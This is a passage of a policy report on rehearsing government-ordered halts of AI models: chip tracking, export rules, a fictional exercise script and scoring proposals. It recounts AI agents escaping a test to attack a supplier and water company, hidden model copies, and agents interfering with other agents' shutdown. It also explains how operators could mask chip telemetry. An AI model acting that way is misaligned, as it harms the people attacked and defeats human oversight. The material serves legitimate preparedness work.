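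On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software was monitoring more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single large AI campus can hold. Nvidia wants to stop chips being smuggled to China, and will also keep checking customers' sites in person. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse.

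In a halt, the software that reports chip readings to Nvidia could provide evidence that work has stopped, because the readings should fall when chips go idle. But it doesn't identify which model the chips are running. If an operator follows a staged ramp-down and gives the chips a harmless calculation to keep the grid steady, the readings will stay high even though the dangerous model is off. An operator who wants to hide something could switch off the reporting software, but Nvidia would at least see from the gap in the data that something had changed.

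### Finding the chips

To order a halt abroad, a government first needs to know where the machines are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method, which relies on chips being able to prove their identity. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to that limit. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer by speeding up the signal.

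The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but an area that size in Northern Virginia contains a great many data centres, and someone has to know which one to go to. A chipmaker's sales and delivery records would probably be more useful to a minister, since they contain addresses.

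#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of this compulsory, but its requirements have softened since 2025. That year's Senate text, on the U.S. Congress website, would have required location verification within 180 days of enactment. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a lighter version, which did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026). In June, Huizenga (2026) offered the text as an addition to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This draft would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules and would accept on-site audits as well as signal timing.

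It also has two limits that matter for a halt: it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. The department could keep a record of where each covered chip abroad is and who is currently using it.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Act. Eastland reports for Bloomberg, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed the day before to attach it to the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The final text may differ from Huizenga's draft. If the record-keeping requirement survives, American officials may eventually have a better list of large clusters in Malaysia than of those in Virginia. Planners of an American exercise would have to get the domestic list from the cloud companies.

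### What a chipmaker could usefully do

A chipmaker's most valuable contribution is a list of large clusters. The simulation cell could ask, "Which sites in this country have more than 10,000 of your data-centre chips, and whom do we call?" Evaluators would time the answer and check it against the scenario. They should also note whether the chipmaker's lawyers allow it to release customers' names, because without them officials would struggle to reach the right people at night.

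The chipmaker's engineers could also advise on firmware. After agents have held administrator rights over a data centre's machines, the owner needs to know whether the chips are safe to use again. Wrong advice could lead the owner to restart machines that the agents can still get into. The chipmaker might suggest new firmware that limits power, but the owner would have to install it, and nobody should test new firmware on thousands of machines during an attack.

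The weakest measure is for a chipmaker to refuse software updates, repairs and replacement parts, because the chips keep working without them for weeks or months. This may put pressure on an owner who has refused to cooperate for some time, but it won't help on the first night, and it could do harm if the owner needs an urgent security fix.

### Copies abroad and open-weight models

If Amazon runs Astra in Singapore, a US order to Amazon should cover that copy, since Amazon controls the machines. Singapore's government might object, especially if its hospitals use the model, but Amazon could obey within the hour. The order is much weaker if a foreign company runs Astra in its own data centre. American officials would then need help from that country's government, or leverage over the chips.

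The United States gained some leverage in November 2026, when BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs permission to give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power, even on chips it has already installed. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Exporters are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, which a halt exercise could use to identify who is behind an account. But the rule concerns Chinese access, so it would not let Washington stop a Brazilian company from running a dangerous model for Brazilian customers.

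Cloud companies can drop an open-weight model from their catalogues, but that doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a model its developer never released.

Copies of very large models are a little easier to trace. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Running it would take at least 13 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, or seven if the user compresses the weights to half a byte each. Most people would have to rent such a machine, which gives cloud operators some chance of spotting them. Smaller models run on a laptop, so defenders have to protect the targets instead, by changing passwords and repairing software. A minister announcing a halt should explain this plainly to the public, because claiming that a model is off while thousands of copies remain would damage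 the credibility of the next order.

### Why these firms have seldom played

Developers and chipmakers have rarely joined exercises with anyone who could order a halt, partly because they are usually not required to. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber of CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that American companies need not cooperate with the government except under some regulations, contracts and emergency powers, and that many cannot share what they know because the data is proprietary. It urges officials to keep inviting industry to exercises such as Cyber Storm.

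Companies probably have other worries that they are less likely to admit. If an engineer says in an exercise that a model takes three hours to withdraw, a regulator can use that figure later, and any competitor in the room hears it too. Sales departments may also not want customers to think about the service disappearing.

Confidentiality would deal with some of this. Exercise control could hear from each company separately, and the public after-action report could give times without naming companies. A 2002 American law already keeps some of the critical infrastructure information that companies volunteer to the government out of public release and civil lawsuits. Details of an AI model's off switch may not qualify, so government lawyers should settle that before the first planning meeting. They could also promise in writing that regulators will not punish a company for a weakness it reveals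 in the exercise if it fixes the weakness by an agreed date. The promise should not cover real incidents, or a company could confess to one in an exercise to escape punishment.

Firms would also benefit from the exercise. In June Anthropic had to cut off every customer because it could not carry out the government's order as written. A developer that has rehearsed with officials can explain beforehand which narrower orders would work. Cloud companies could agree on a common halt notice instead of inventing one under pressure. Nvidia, which is under heavy scrutiny in Congress, announced in November that it would create a team to test the national security risks of its products and customers, and that team would be an obvious one to invite.

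Customers may also create some pressure. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent, according to ITPro. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in that result, but even if the true share is half as large, a tested switch would be a selling point for a developer.

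Planners could begin by sending each company its rows from the table below and asking it to correct them confidentially. The speeds are estimates that assume the company is willing to act and has someone on duty, and they exclude the time an official needs to decide.

| Party | Action | Likely speed | Side effects | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Block known accounts | Minutes | Victims of hijacked accounts lose service | Requests from those accounts fail |
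| Developer | Withdraw the model from its own service | Minutes to a few hours | All direct customers lose it | Outsiders' test requests fail |
| Developer | Stop a training run or internal test | Minutes, plus time to save a checkpoint | Lost work | Job records, which an inspector would have to see |
| Developer | Lock the weights | Hours | Slows repair and safety testing | Access records |
| Cloud operator | Refuse the model at every address and in every region | Minutes to hours | Customers who buy through that cloud lose it | Test requests on every route; the operator's records show whether the model is unloaded |
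| Cloud operator | Cut a tenant off from the network | Minutes | The tenant's own customers lose service | Traffic stops |
| Cloud operator | Shut down machines or a building | Under an hour if staff control the backup supply | Other tenants go dark, and recovery may take most of a day | An inspector on site, and readings from both the grid and the generators |
| Chipmaker | List large clusters | Hours to days | Exposes customers' information | Comparison with delivery records and site visits |
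| Chipmaker | Withhold updates and parts | Weeks or longer | Machines miss security fixes | Support records, which don't show that the model has stopped |
| Sharing platform | Remove an open-weight model's files | Minutes to hours | Researchers and defenders lose access | The download fails; existing copies remain |

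## A worked script, from first alert to restart

The script below is for a two-day distributed exercise in Tarvia, a fictional country, with a parallel executive tabletop for the minister. The companies, AI models, times and figures are also fictional, but most of the events copy real ones from between 2024 and 2026.

GridEx VIII held its executive tabletop the day after distributed play ended, so the executives' decisions could not affect what the control rooms did. In Tarvia, the minister instead meets with advisers three times during play, for a little over four hours in total, and the other players must carry out the minister's decisions.

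### The setting

- The developer sells an AI model called Ostrel 5 and is testing Ostrel 6, which is not yet on sale.
- Kestin, a cloud operator, resells Ostrel 5 from its own data centres under separate accounts.
- Dunmore, another cloud operator, rents out bare machines. The developer runs its tests on some of them.
- The chipmaker receives readings from its chips in both operators' data centres.
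- The grid operator balances the country's electricity and uses Ostrel 5 to plan repair crews' work.
- The hospital network runs 14 hospitals and uses Ostrel 5, bought through Kestin, to sort laboratory results by urgency.
- The regulator takes reports of cyberattacks and AI incidents, and advises the minister.
- The interior minister can order a company to restrict or stop an AI system after an incident. An order lapses after 72 hours unless the minister renews it, and a company that appeals must obey in the meantime.

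The scenario starts on a mild Saturday in May. The exercise itself takes place on a Tuesday and a Wednesday, but exercise control lets players use only their organisations' weekend telephone numbers. The scenario is set on a weekend because the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and because a mild Sunday is a bad time for a grid to lose a large customer.

Only exercise control knows the whole story. The developer has launched 400 agents on Ostrel 6 to measure their hacking skills. The agents have reached the internet, where they attack a software supplier and later one of its customers, a water company, because they expect to find help with their test there. When the developer ends the test, 360 agents stop. The software of the other 40 keeps running on Dunmore's machines and can still reach a model in two ways. It has stolen several Kestin accounts that give access to Ostrel 5,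 and it has found a spare copy of Ostrel 6 that an engineer started two weeks earlier and never added to the developer's list. The agents take about 160 actions an hour until the test ends, close to the Hugging Face average. After that, the remaining 40 take 60 an hour in total, or 20 if they also lose access to Ostrel 5.

### The events list

The simulation cell plays the organisations marked with an asterisk. If a player would learn something from its own records, exercise control supplies those records.

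| No. | Time | From | To | Content | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saturday, 09:10 | Software supplier* | Regulator's duty desk | "Someone has been in our servers since 04:00 with stolen passwords, taking about 160 actions an hour. We shut them out at 07:00 and they came back. We look after software for water companies." | Gives the caller a name and direct number, asks for the attacker's server names, and sends them to the developer and both cloud operators by 09:40 |
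| 2 | 10:15 | Exercise control: Dunmore's rental records | Dunmore | One server name belongs to a machine that the developer rents. Dunmore cannot see what it is running. | Tells the regulator and the developer, and saves its traffic records |
| 3 | 10:50 | Exercise control: the developer's test team | Developer's security duty manager | "That's one of our hacking tests. It's supposed to scan things. There's no need to stop it." | Asks what the agents have reached outside the test, cuts the test off from the internet, and tells the regulator whose machine it is |
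| 4 | 11:40 | Water company* | Regulator | "Somebody has logged in to our pump controls with the software supplier's password. They have read the settings and changed nothing so far." | Links the two attacks, warns the supplier's other customers, asks whether staff can run the pumps by hand, and alerts the minister's office |
| 5 | 12:20 | Exercise control: the developer's job records | Developer | The test launched 400 agents. Their original instructions mention neither victim. Their files include a storage account that the supplier also found. | Tells the regulator at once, and says what it has not yet checked |
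| 6 | 13:00 | Regulator | Minister | A summary of the evidence. The developer offers to end the test at 13:40, after saving its work, and asks the minister not to issue an order. | Decides whether to ask or order |
| 7 | 14:10 | Exercise control: Kestin's traffic records | Kestin | An accountancy firm's account is sending Ostrel 5 thirty times its usual traffic. The requests come from Dunmore's machines. | Blocks the account, looks for others like it, and tells the developer and the regulator |
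| 8 | 14:30 | Exercise control: the hospitals' IT desk | Hospital network's duty director | "3,000 lab results arrive every hour. Without Ostrel 5, staff can read 2,000. An older version takes 90 minutes to start." | Starts the older version now and sends the figures to the regulator, in time for the minister's decision at 14:45 |
| 9 | 15:15 | Minister | Developer and Kestin | The minister's written request or order on Ostrel 5 | Each reads it back, says what it cannot do as written, and gives a completion time |
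| 10 | 16:10 | Developer, Kestin and water company* | Regulator | Developer: "Our list shows all 400 agents ended." Kestin: "The restriction is in place." Water company: "Someone logged in at 16:02." | Tells the minister that nobody has confirmed a stop, asks the developer how its list works, and asks Dunmore to look for the agents' software |
| 11 | Sunday, 09:10 | Exercise control: Dunmore's records | Dunmore | The logins resumed when the water company reconnected. Machines in Hall 2 are still sending requests to a model. Someone has changed the passwords on the network equipment, so Dunmore cannot cut the hall off remotely. | Sends technicians to the hall, tells the regulator, and lists the hall's other tenants |
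| 12 | 09:40 | Exercise control: grid readings | Grid operator | Demand is 7,000 MW and most power stations are near minimum output. They can absorb a drop of 30 MW a minute. Dunmore's campus draws 480 MW. | Warns the minister and Dunmore against switching off the whole campus at once, and offers a schedule before the minister's decision at 10:00 |
| 13 | 11:15 | Exercise control: chip readings | Chipmaker | Of the 2,400 chips that the developer rents from Dunmore, 2,300 are idle. The other 100 stopped reporting at 10:20. | Tells the regulator that it cannot confirm a stop. The regulator sends an inspector to find the 100 chips |
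| 14 | 13:00, nine days later | Exercise control: the developer's test results | Developer | Two separate controls now block the agents' route to the internet. Yesterday staff found one more copy of Ostrel 6 on an unlisted machine. | Reports the extra copy and applies to restart, for the minister's decision at 14:00 |
| 15 | 15:00 | Exercise control: Kestin's help desk | Kestin | Thousands of customers have reconnected within minutes and replies are slow. The hospitals are in the queue. | Lets hospitals and utilities in first and publishes times for everyone else |

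Inject 1 tests two things Cyber Storm IX players asked for. CISA reports that they thought a personal acknowledgement would encourage faster and more detailed reports, and that they wanted the government to share technical details as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete report. So the caller should get a person's name, and the server names should go out within half an hour, before anyone knows what they mean.

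Duty officers may fail to pass evidence upwards, and a minister cannot decide without it. Exercise control should therefore have a standard briefing ready for each sitting, and evaluators should note which of its facts the players had already passed up. The supplier and the water company disconnect from outside networks at 17:00 on Saturday, which is why the night is quiet.

No decision on Saturday can end the attack, because nobody finds the spare copy of Ostrel 6 until an inspector reaches the 100 silent chips around noon on Sunday. This keeps the second day on schedule. Better decisions should still make a difference, so the agents slow down when the players cut off a route. Exercise control should explain at the hotwash that the script kept the attack going, or some players will go home believing that a full stop doesn't work.

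| Stage | Injects | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained intrusion | 1 | Hugging Face caught an intruder in July 2026 without knowing whose it was |
| Trace to the developer's machines | 2, 5 | Hugging Face and OpenAI matched a server name, a storage account and stolen passwords on 20 July |
| Doubtful first answer | 3 | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a test on 27 June and let it run |
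| Second site | 4 | OpenAI's agents also broke into a program that another organisation ran on Modal |
| Partial restriction | 6–9 | The American bill's graduated measures, and the June directive that Anthropic could not carry out as written |
| Conflicting reports | 10, 11 | Agents regained access on 19 July with material that others had left behind; an automatic stop failed in September |
| Grid warning | 12 | Data centres dropped off the grid in Virginia in July 2024 and July 2026 |
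| Verification | 13 | OpenAI found a leftover version on 29 July; Nvidia now monitors fleets of chips |
| Restart | 14, 15 | OpenAI resumed training in October 2026; Amazon's cloud had a backlog after its 2025 failure |

Two elements of this script are not based on any known case. In the public accounts of 2026, no agents moved from their developer's model to a reseller's, and nobody cut the power to a shared data centre to stop an AI. Planners should expect more argument about whether these elements are realistic, and should have an engineer check them.

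### Asking the developer, or ordering it

At 13:00 on Saturday the minister knows that one stolen password links the two attacks, and a server name and a storage account link them to the developer. The developer has found that nobody told its agents to attack. That finding would justify stopping Ostrel 6 wherever it runs under the same conditions. Nobody knows whether there are other victims.

The legal adviser says that an order will take 50 minutes to draft, discuss with the regulator and sign. It would arrive at 13:50, ten minutes after the developer says it will have finished. If the minister waits for the signature and the test keeps running, the agents will take about 130 more actions. Accepting the developer's offer would allow about 107 more actions, to save the results of a test that has already gone wrong.

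The best choice is probably for the minister to telephone the developer, ask it to stop immediately without saving, and tell the lawyers to have an order ready to sign if the test is still running at 13:50. The trace could still be wrong, and a mistaken order would publicly accuse a company, while a mistaken call would lose the developer an afternoon's testing.

The minister can partly fix the weaknesses of a request by putting it in writing. It should cover "every copy of Ostrel 6, whoever started it", because "stop the test" would leave out the spare copy, which belongs to another project. It should also ask the developer to save records before cleaning up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages. They were right to clean up quickly, but investigators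 would want copies of those accounts and repositories, and only an order would legally oblige a company to keep them.

Some ministers will prefer to issue an order first because the developer's test team has already dismissed one warning. That is reasonable, as long as someone also phones the developer. An order would clearly be better if several companies had to act at the same time.

### Restricting Ostrel 5, or stopping it

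By 14:45 the developer has ended the test and the agents have slowed to 60 actions an hour, but some of them are now using the product that hospitals depend on. Nobody knows how many accounts the agents hold. Kestin blocked the accountancy firm's account at 14:20 and found another like it at 14:35.

The hospitals' figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. Suppose Ostrel 5 stops at 15:15 and nobody has started the older version, which takes 90 minutes to get ready. In that time, 3,000 results arrive each hour and staff read 2,000, so 1,500 pile up. If 2 percent are urgent, about 30 urgent results are waiting. If the duty director started the older version at 14:30, it is ready at 16:00, 45 minutes after the stop, and about 15 urgent results are waiting.

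| Option | Effect on the agents | Effect on the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Block stolen accounts as Kestin finds them | They move to the next account | None |
| Switch off Ostrel 5's built-in tools for everyone | Very little | Sorting continues; software that writes to patient records may stop |
| Refuse every account except those of listed hospitals and utilities | They lose Ostrel 5, unless they hold a listed account | None for those on the list |
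| Stop Ostrel 5 for everyone | They lose Ostrel 5 | About 15 to 30 urgent results wait |

The most tempting mistake is to switch off Kestin's tools, because that sounds precise. But the agents' own software runs on Dunmore's machines and can turn Ostrel 5's plain text into commands without them. Exercise control should have an engineer on call to explain this if a player asks.

The list of permitted accounts looks best. Kestin's billing records should show which accounts belong to hospitals. The list will have gaps, since resellers may hold some accounts and nobody can think of every clinic in half an hour. The notice therefore needs a telephone number for clinics left off it. The minister could add that Ostrel 5 will stop for everyone at 16:00, when the older version is ready, if the attack has not ended by then.

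Waiting from 15:15 to 16:00 allows about 45 more actions. Whether that is tolerable depends almost entirely on whether the water company's staff can run the pumps by hand. If they can, the agents can do much less damage, and the minister can reasonably wait to protect the hospitals. If they can't, 15 late laboratory results may be the smaller harm. A good player therefore calls the water company before arguing about Ostrel 5.

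If the minister has not decided by 15:15, exercise control issues the list as an order so that play can continue.

### Cutting the power to shared machines

On Sunday morning Dunmore sees suspicious traffic only from Hall 2, but someone has changed the passwords on the equipment that reports the traffic, so the agents could be in all four halls. Each hall draws 120 MW, and the campus draws almost 7 percent of Tarvia's demand, nearly twice the share that PJM lost in July 2026.

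There are three ways to proceed.

1. Technicians unplug Hall 2's network cables by hand, which takes 50 minutes. The machines keep running and keep their memory for investigators, and the agents take at most 50 more actions.
2. Dunmore shuts down Hall 2 in about 15 minutes, including its batteries and generators. Twelve other tenants go dark. One is the hospital network, which keeps its backup patient records there.
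3. Dunmore shuts down the campus. At 30 MW a minute the power stations need four minutes to absorb each hall, so the last hall goes off after 12 minutes. Doing it all at once would be a gamble with the whole country's supply.

Unplugging the cables is the better choice while the water company can stay disconnected, because the extra 35 minutes then help the agents very little. Restarting a hall after a power cut could take most of a day, and if the agents have already moved to Hall 3, the cut would shut down twelve tenants and destroy evidence without stopping them. The minister should still use the 35 minutes to prepare for a power cut by sending staff to the generators, giving the grid operator a schedule, and warning the tenants.

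The opposite mistake is to wait for certainty while the agents reach something that can kill people. Exercise control keeps a contingency inject for this, in which the water company reports that a pump setting has changed and that its staff no longer trust the manual controls. Hall 2 should then shut down immediately. If the attack continues, the other halls should follow on the grid operator's schedule.

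The script also includes a trap: the hospital network plans to take its main patient records offline for maintenance from 11:00 to 14:00, leaving the backup in Hall 2 as the only copy staff can read. Exercise control reveals this only if somebody asks the hospitals before deciding. The hospitals can postpone the maintenance with one telephone call.

The power cut may also make the conflicting reports worse. The chipmaker gets no readings from a hall without power, so it can't tell that hall from one where somebody has switched off the reporting software. The 100 chips not reporting in inject 13 could run seven copies of a model with a trillion weights, at 13 chips each, so the regulator has to send someone to inspect them.

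### Allowing a restart

The repairs take nine days in the scenario, so exercise control moves the clock forward over lunch. The jump also brings different versions of the story back together. Whatever the minister chose at the weekend, exercise control announces that Ostrel 5 has been off for everyone since Sunday evening and that nobody has seen an attack since then.

The developer wants both models back. The hospitals want Ostrel 5, because it put only 1 percent of urgent results in the wrong pile, while the older version puts 3 percent there. With 1,440 urgent results a day, the older version makes about 29 extra mistakes daily. The regulator would like a second team to repeat the developer's tests, which would take five days and lead to about 144 more mistakes.

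The minister should decide on the two models separately because they failed in different ways. Ostrel 6 went beyond its instructions, while Ostrel 5 answered requests from stolen accounts. Most of the repair for Ostrel 5 therefore falls to Kestin, which must cancel those accounts and detect any further stolen ones. The minister could reasonably let hospitals and utilities have Ostrel 5 back that afternoon, add other customers over the next two days, and keep Ostrel 6 locked except for tests on named machines. After the July attack, OpenAI similarly cleared each kind of work separately, with network limits and extra monitoring, and did not automatically approve even its lower-risk hacking tests.

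The extra copy found yesterday should worry the minister because it suggests that the developer's list is still incomplete, which makes the developer's assurance less reliable. The regulator should also choose which dates outside reviewers examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the alert of 27 June and the break-ins of 19 July. In Tarvia, the developer offers the reviewers the Saturday and Sunday of the attack, and a good regulator asks for the previous month as well.

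Restarting too early could let a hidden copy of the AI loose again. It would also make the next halt order harder to enforce, because companies and hospitals would remember that the minister had wrongly declared this one over. But each extra day of the halt harms patients, and the press can count them. Exercise control should have a journalist ask the minister how many patients the halt has harmed.

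The developer's lawyer then asks whether the order covers Ostrel 7, a product due next month that is built on the same base as Ostrel 6. A real version of this problem came up in July. OpenAI says that one of the models that broke into its systems came from the same family as Astra, its next product, but that its later training was different. An order that covers "derivatives" without defining them could stop a product nobody has complained about, but omitting the word could exempt a copy under another name. To settle the question, the minister should ask the regulator to test Ostrel 7 before its release.

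The public needs one place to look for updates. OpenAI first announced the July incident on a web page (OpenAI, 2026), then added dated updates to the top of that page on 29 July and 26 August. The developer in Tarvia can use a mock web page in the same way, and list in each update which customers have Ostrel 5 back and when the others will get it.

### Three branches

#### A human attacker

In this branch the developer's test ended on Friday. A criminal has stolen an engineer's password and used it to start machines that the developer rents from Dunmore. Everything up to 12:20 looks the same, and the test team still claims the activity is theirs, but here they are honestly mistaken.

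Inject 5 changes so that the developer's records show that the engineer's account started the attacking machine at 03:50 and that she is on leave. Inject 7 is removed, and at 16:10 the water company receives a demand for money. The players should treat the attack as a crime, keep the password changes, lift any restriction on either model within half an hour, and correct what they told the hospitals. Acting faster won't help them tell the two cases apart, because they need the record of who launched what.

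People who have signed up for an AI emergency exercise will expect an AI to be responsible. The organisers should instead invite them to a cyber exercise, prepare one set of injects in which an AI is responsible and another in which it isn't, and draw lots the evening before to decide which set to use.

#### A developer that contests the order

At 15:30 on Saturday the developer's lawyer calls to say that the developer will not restrict Ostrel 5. The lawyer argues that the agents were taking a test and that the law does not cover tests. The lawyer adds that Ostrel 5 has done nothing wrong, and that restricting it would make the developer's customers suffer for a problem at Kestin.

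The US House of Representatives bill would let the government go to court before the deadline has passed, over a violation that "is about to occur", and subpoena documents and testimony. Neither would be quick on a Saturday afternoon. The fastest route is a separate order to Kestin, since the agents reach Ostrel 5 through Kestin's accounts.

The lawyer is also partly right. The agents have no accounts with the developer, so an order that restricted only Kestin would have the same effect on them and spare the developer's direct customers. Exercise control can have a retired judge hear both sides by telephone for 20 minutes and ask the government what a narrower order would miss. If the minister then rewrites the order, evaluators should count that as a success.

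#### A copy abroad

At 11:40 on Sunday the regulator in Sollen, a neighbouring country, reports that machines in Tarvia are sending requests to a data centre in Sollen. Its owner runs Ostrel 5 for Sollen's hospitals, under licence from the developer. The regulator wants the evidence and a reply from somebody with authority within 30 minutes.

Tarvia can't order the foreign company to do anything. Even the American bill allows investigations abroad only where other law permits them. The players should ask for something small that Sollen's minister can easily accept, such as refusing requests from Dunmore's addresses, and send the server names and times that prove the case. In 2024, Cyber Storm's partner countries often held such details back. A regulator in Sollen who receives only a general warning has no good reason to act against a service the country's hospitals use.

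If Sollen refuses, the technicians in Hall 2 can still block the traffic from the Tarvian side. Exercise control should also try a version in which Kestin runs the foreign copy. Kestin could then switch off that copy itself, and the argument would be about whether Sollen's government should have been told first.

### What stays simulated, and who plays the absent firms

As in Cyber Storm, exercise control simulates the attacks and players communicate through their usual channels. Nobody throttles a model, changes a working password or touches a circuit breaker. The telephone calls, contact lists, legal advice and drafting of the order are real. The hospital network also sends one real ward a halt notice, marked as an exercise, to measure how long it takes to arrive. The ward keeps using its software.

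Sending exercise messages through the usual channels carries some risk. Besides putting an exercise warning at the start and end of each message, planners should use account numbers and server names that don't exist, and agree on a phrase that means a real emergency has begun. AI agents may add a newer risk. If a company lets an agent read its incident mailbox and act on what it finds, a mock order to disable a model could lead the agent to disable a real one. Exercise control should deliver these orders by telephone or to a mailbox that only people read.

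For Cyber Storm IX, CISA (2022) planned a control cell in which representatives of the participating organisations worked beside the planners. Each firm in Tarvia should send the cell one person who knows the script, and keep that person away from its players. The firms should also check their own rows of the events list before the exercise. About 250 people attended the CISA meeting that settled the list for Cyber Storm IX, but a morning with 20 people should be enough for eight organisations.

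If a firm declines to take part, the simulation cell plays it from a written card that states what the firm can switch off, how long each step takes, and what it will refuse to do and why. Without a card, a friendly volunteer will probably make the company far too helpful. Former employees are the best people to play the firm, and rivals' employees are the worst. The developer is the hardest firm to replace because it needs separate people for the test team and the security desk, and the chipmaker is the easiest. Planners looking for somebody who can speak for Dunmore could start with the speakers at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), who included an executive from QTS, a data-centre company.

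Evaluators must mark which times came from real companies and which came from a card, because "20 minutes" written on a card is not evidence of how long a developer would take.

### The two-hour version

Organisations that cannot spare two days can run a shorter version with one room, a facilitator, about ten people and seven of the injects on printed sheets.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
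| 0–10 | The facilitator hands out roles and explains who sells and runs Ostrel 5 |
| 10–30 | Injects 1, 2 and 3. The regulator says whom to call, and the developer gives its first answer |
| 30–55 | Injects 4 and 5. The minister decides whether to ask or order |
| 55–85 | Inject 8 and the hospital figures. The minister decides whether to restrict Ostrel 5 or stop it |
| 85–95 | Inject 10. Each person writes down, without talking, whether the halt has worked |
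| 95–110 | The facilitator jumps nine days ahead, and the group sets conditions for a restart |
| 110–120 | Each person names one thing to fix and who should fix it |

This version omits the decision on cutting the power, because most groups will have nobody who knows the grid. A utility that hosts the session can use that decision in place of the restart. This version also omits every branch except the human attacker, which requires changing only one sheet and keeps a second session from repeating the first.

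CISA already offers packages in this format, with template objectives, scenarios and discussion questions on subjects such as ransomware and phishing, and holds monthly workshops to help people use them. Utilities could run the short version in the years between GridEx exercises, as Graham suggests for the E-ISAC's own small-scale tools.

A session in one room can't show how long anything would take in a real emergency, because nobody has to find a telephone number. One real call would partly make up for that. The organisers get the developer's agreement beforehand. Ten minutes into the session, somebody dials the developer's weekend number on speakerphone and asks for the person who can withdraw a model.

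## What to measure, and what counts as success

A halt exercise can easily produce hundreds of recorded times, notes and opinions, so planners have to decide beforehand which will count. The scoring methods now used in American exercises would miss much of what matters in a halt, because they tend to judge one organisation at a time or set no numerical targets.

### Current scoring methods

Under HSEEP doctrine, an evaluator gives each capability one of four ratings: P (performed without challenges), S (performed with some challenges), M (performed with major challenges) or U (unable to be performed). NDLTCA's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2023), distributed by a North Dakota association of care homes, reserves a P for players who complete the critical tasks in a way that achieves the objectives. TRB's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), from the Transportation Research Board,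 still uses the same four letters.

The letters are quick to assign, but the line between "some" and "major" depends on the evaluator. Each letter also covers only one organisation. URMC's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides*, instructions from a medical centre in Rochester, New York, notes that each organisation's guide is specific to it and not transferable. In a halt, a ministry could earn a P for signing the order on time and a developer a P for obeying it, while the model kept running at a cloud company that neither had called.

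For GridEx V in 2019, NERC graded the objectives of the whole exercise. It counted six of the seven as achieved: exercising response plans, expanding local and regional response, engaging other industries that the grid depends on, improving communication, engaging senior leaders, and gathering lessons. It marked the seventh, more supply-chain participation, as partially achieved, based on participants' feedback. An organiser can meet some of these objectives just by inviting the right people, and a grade of "achieved" doesn't show how quickly the players responded. In describing the reports on the 2023 and 2025 exercises, NERC and E-ISAC's *GridEx VII Lessons Learned Report* and the American Public Power Association mention recommendations and observations but no grades.

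CISA wrote up Cyber Storm IX as eight findings in prose, drawn from observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefs and meetings after play. None of the exercise's four objectives has a number or a deadline. The findings are good at explaining why something went wrong, such as customers misunderstanding their cloud contracts, but much weaker on how often or how badly it did. CISA reports that customers' familiarity with the security of their own cloud systems "varied widely", but a halt planner would want to know how many customers were unprepared and how much time they lost as a result.

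### Proposals for shared criteria and stop drills

In the FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu calls for joint exercises in which agencies and companies agree on what counts as success before they start. Hsu points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another requires investigation and containment. She wants reports to record how long decisions took, whether containment worked, how it affected the service, and what the test left out.

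Homeland Security News Wire argues that an organisation should run its stand-down drill on AI agents working as a team. A study published on 23 September supports this. Its researchers tested 17 models and found that an agent interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. The tests were run under laboratory conditions, but a drill with only one agent could not have revealed the problem.

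Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a drill in enough detail to copy. A test agent starts several harmless simulated changes, including a message waiting to go to a supplier and an account update in a queue. Halfway through, staff withdraw its permission. Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof that this worked, so someone independent then checks whether the queued actions stopped, the passwords stopped working, the tasks the agent had delegated ended, and the logs recorded all this.

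On 16 October 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published with the National Security Agency and CISA ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include drills, severity scores and independent external auditors. California's governor asked in September for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, with independent and continuing checks that they work. Exercise planners still have to turn these ideas into numerical measures.

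### Eight measures for a halt

The measures below are a proposal. All four response times start from the first evidence, which is when the first player receives a report of the attack.

| Measure | Formula | How to count |
|---|---|---|
| Time to attribution | Time players name the right model and operator − time of first evidence | A wrong name does not stop the clock |
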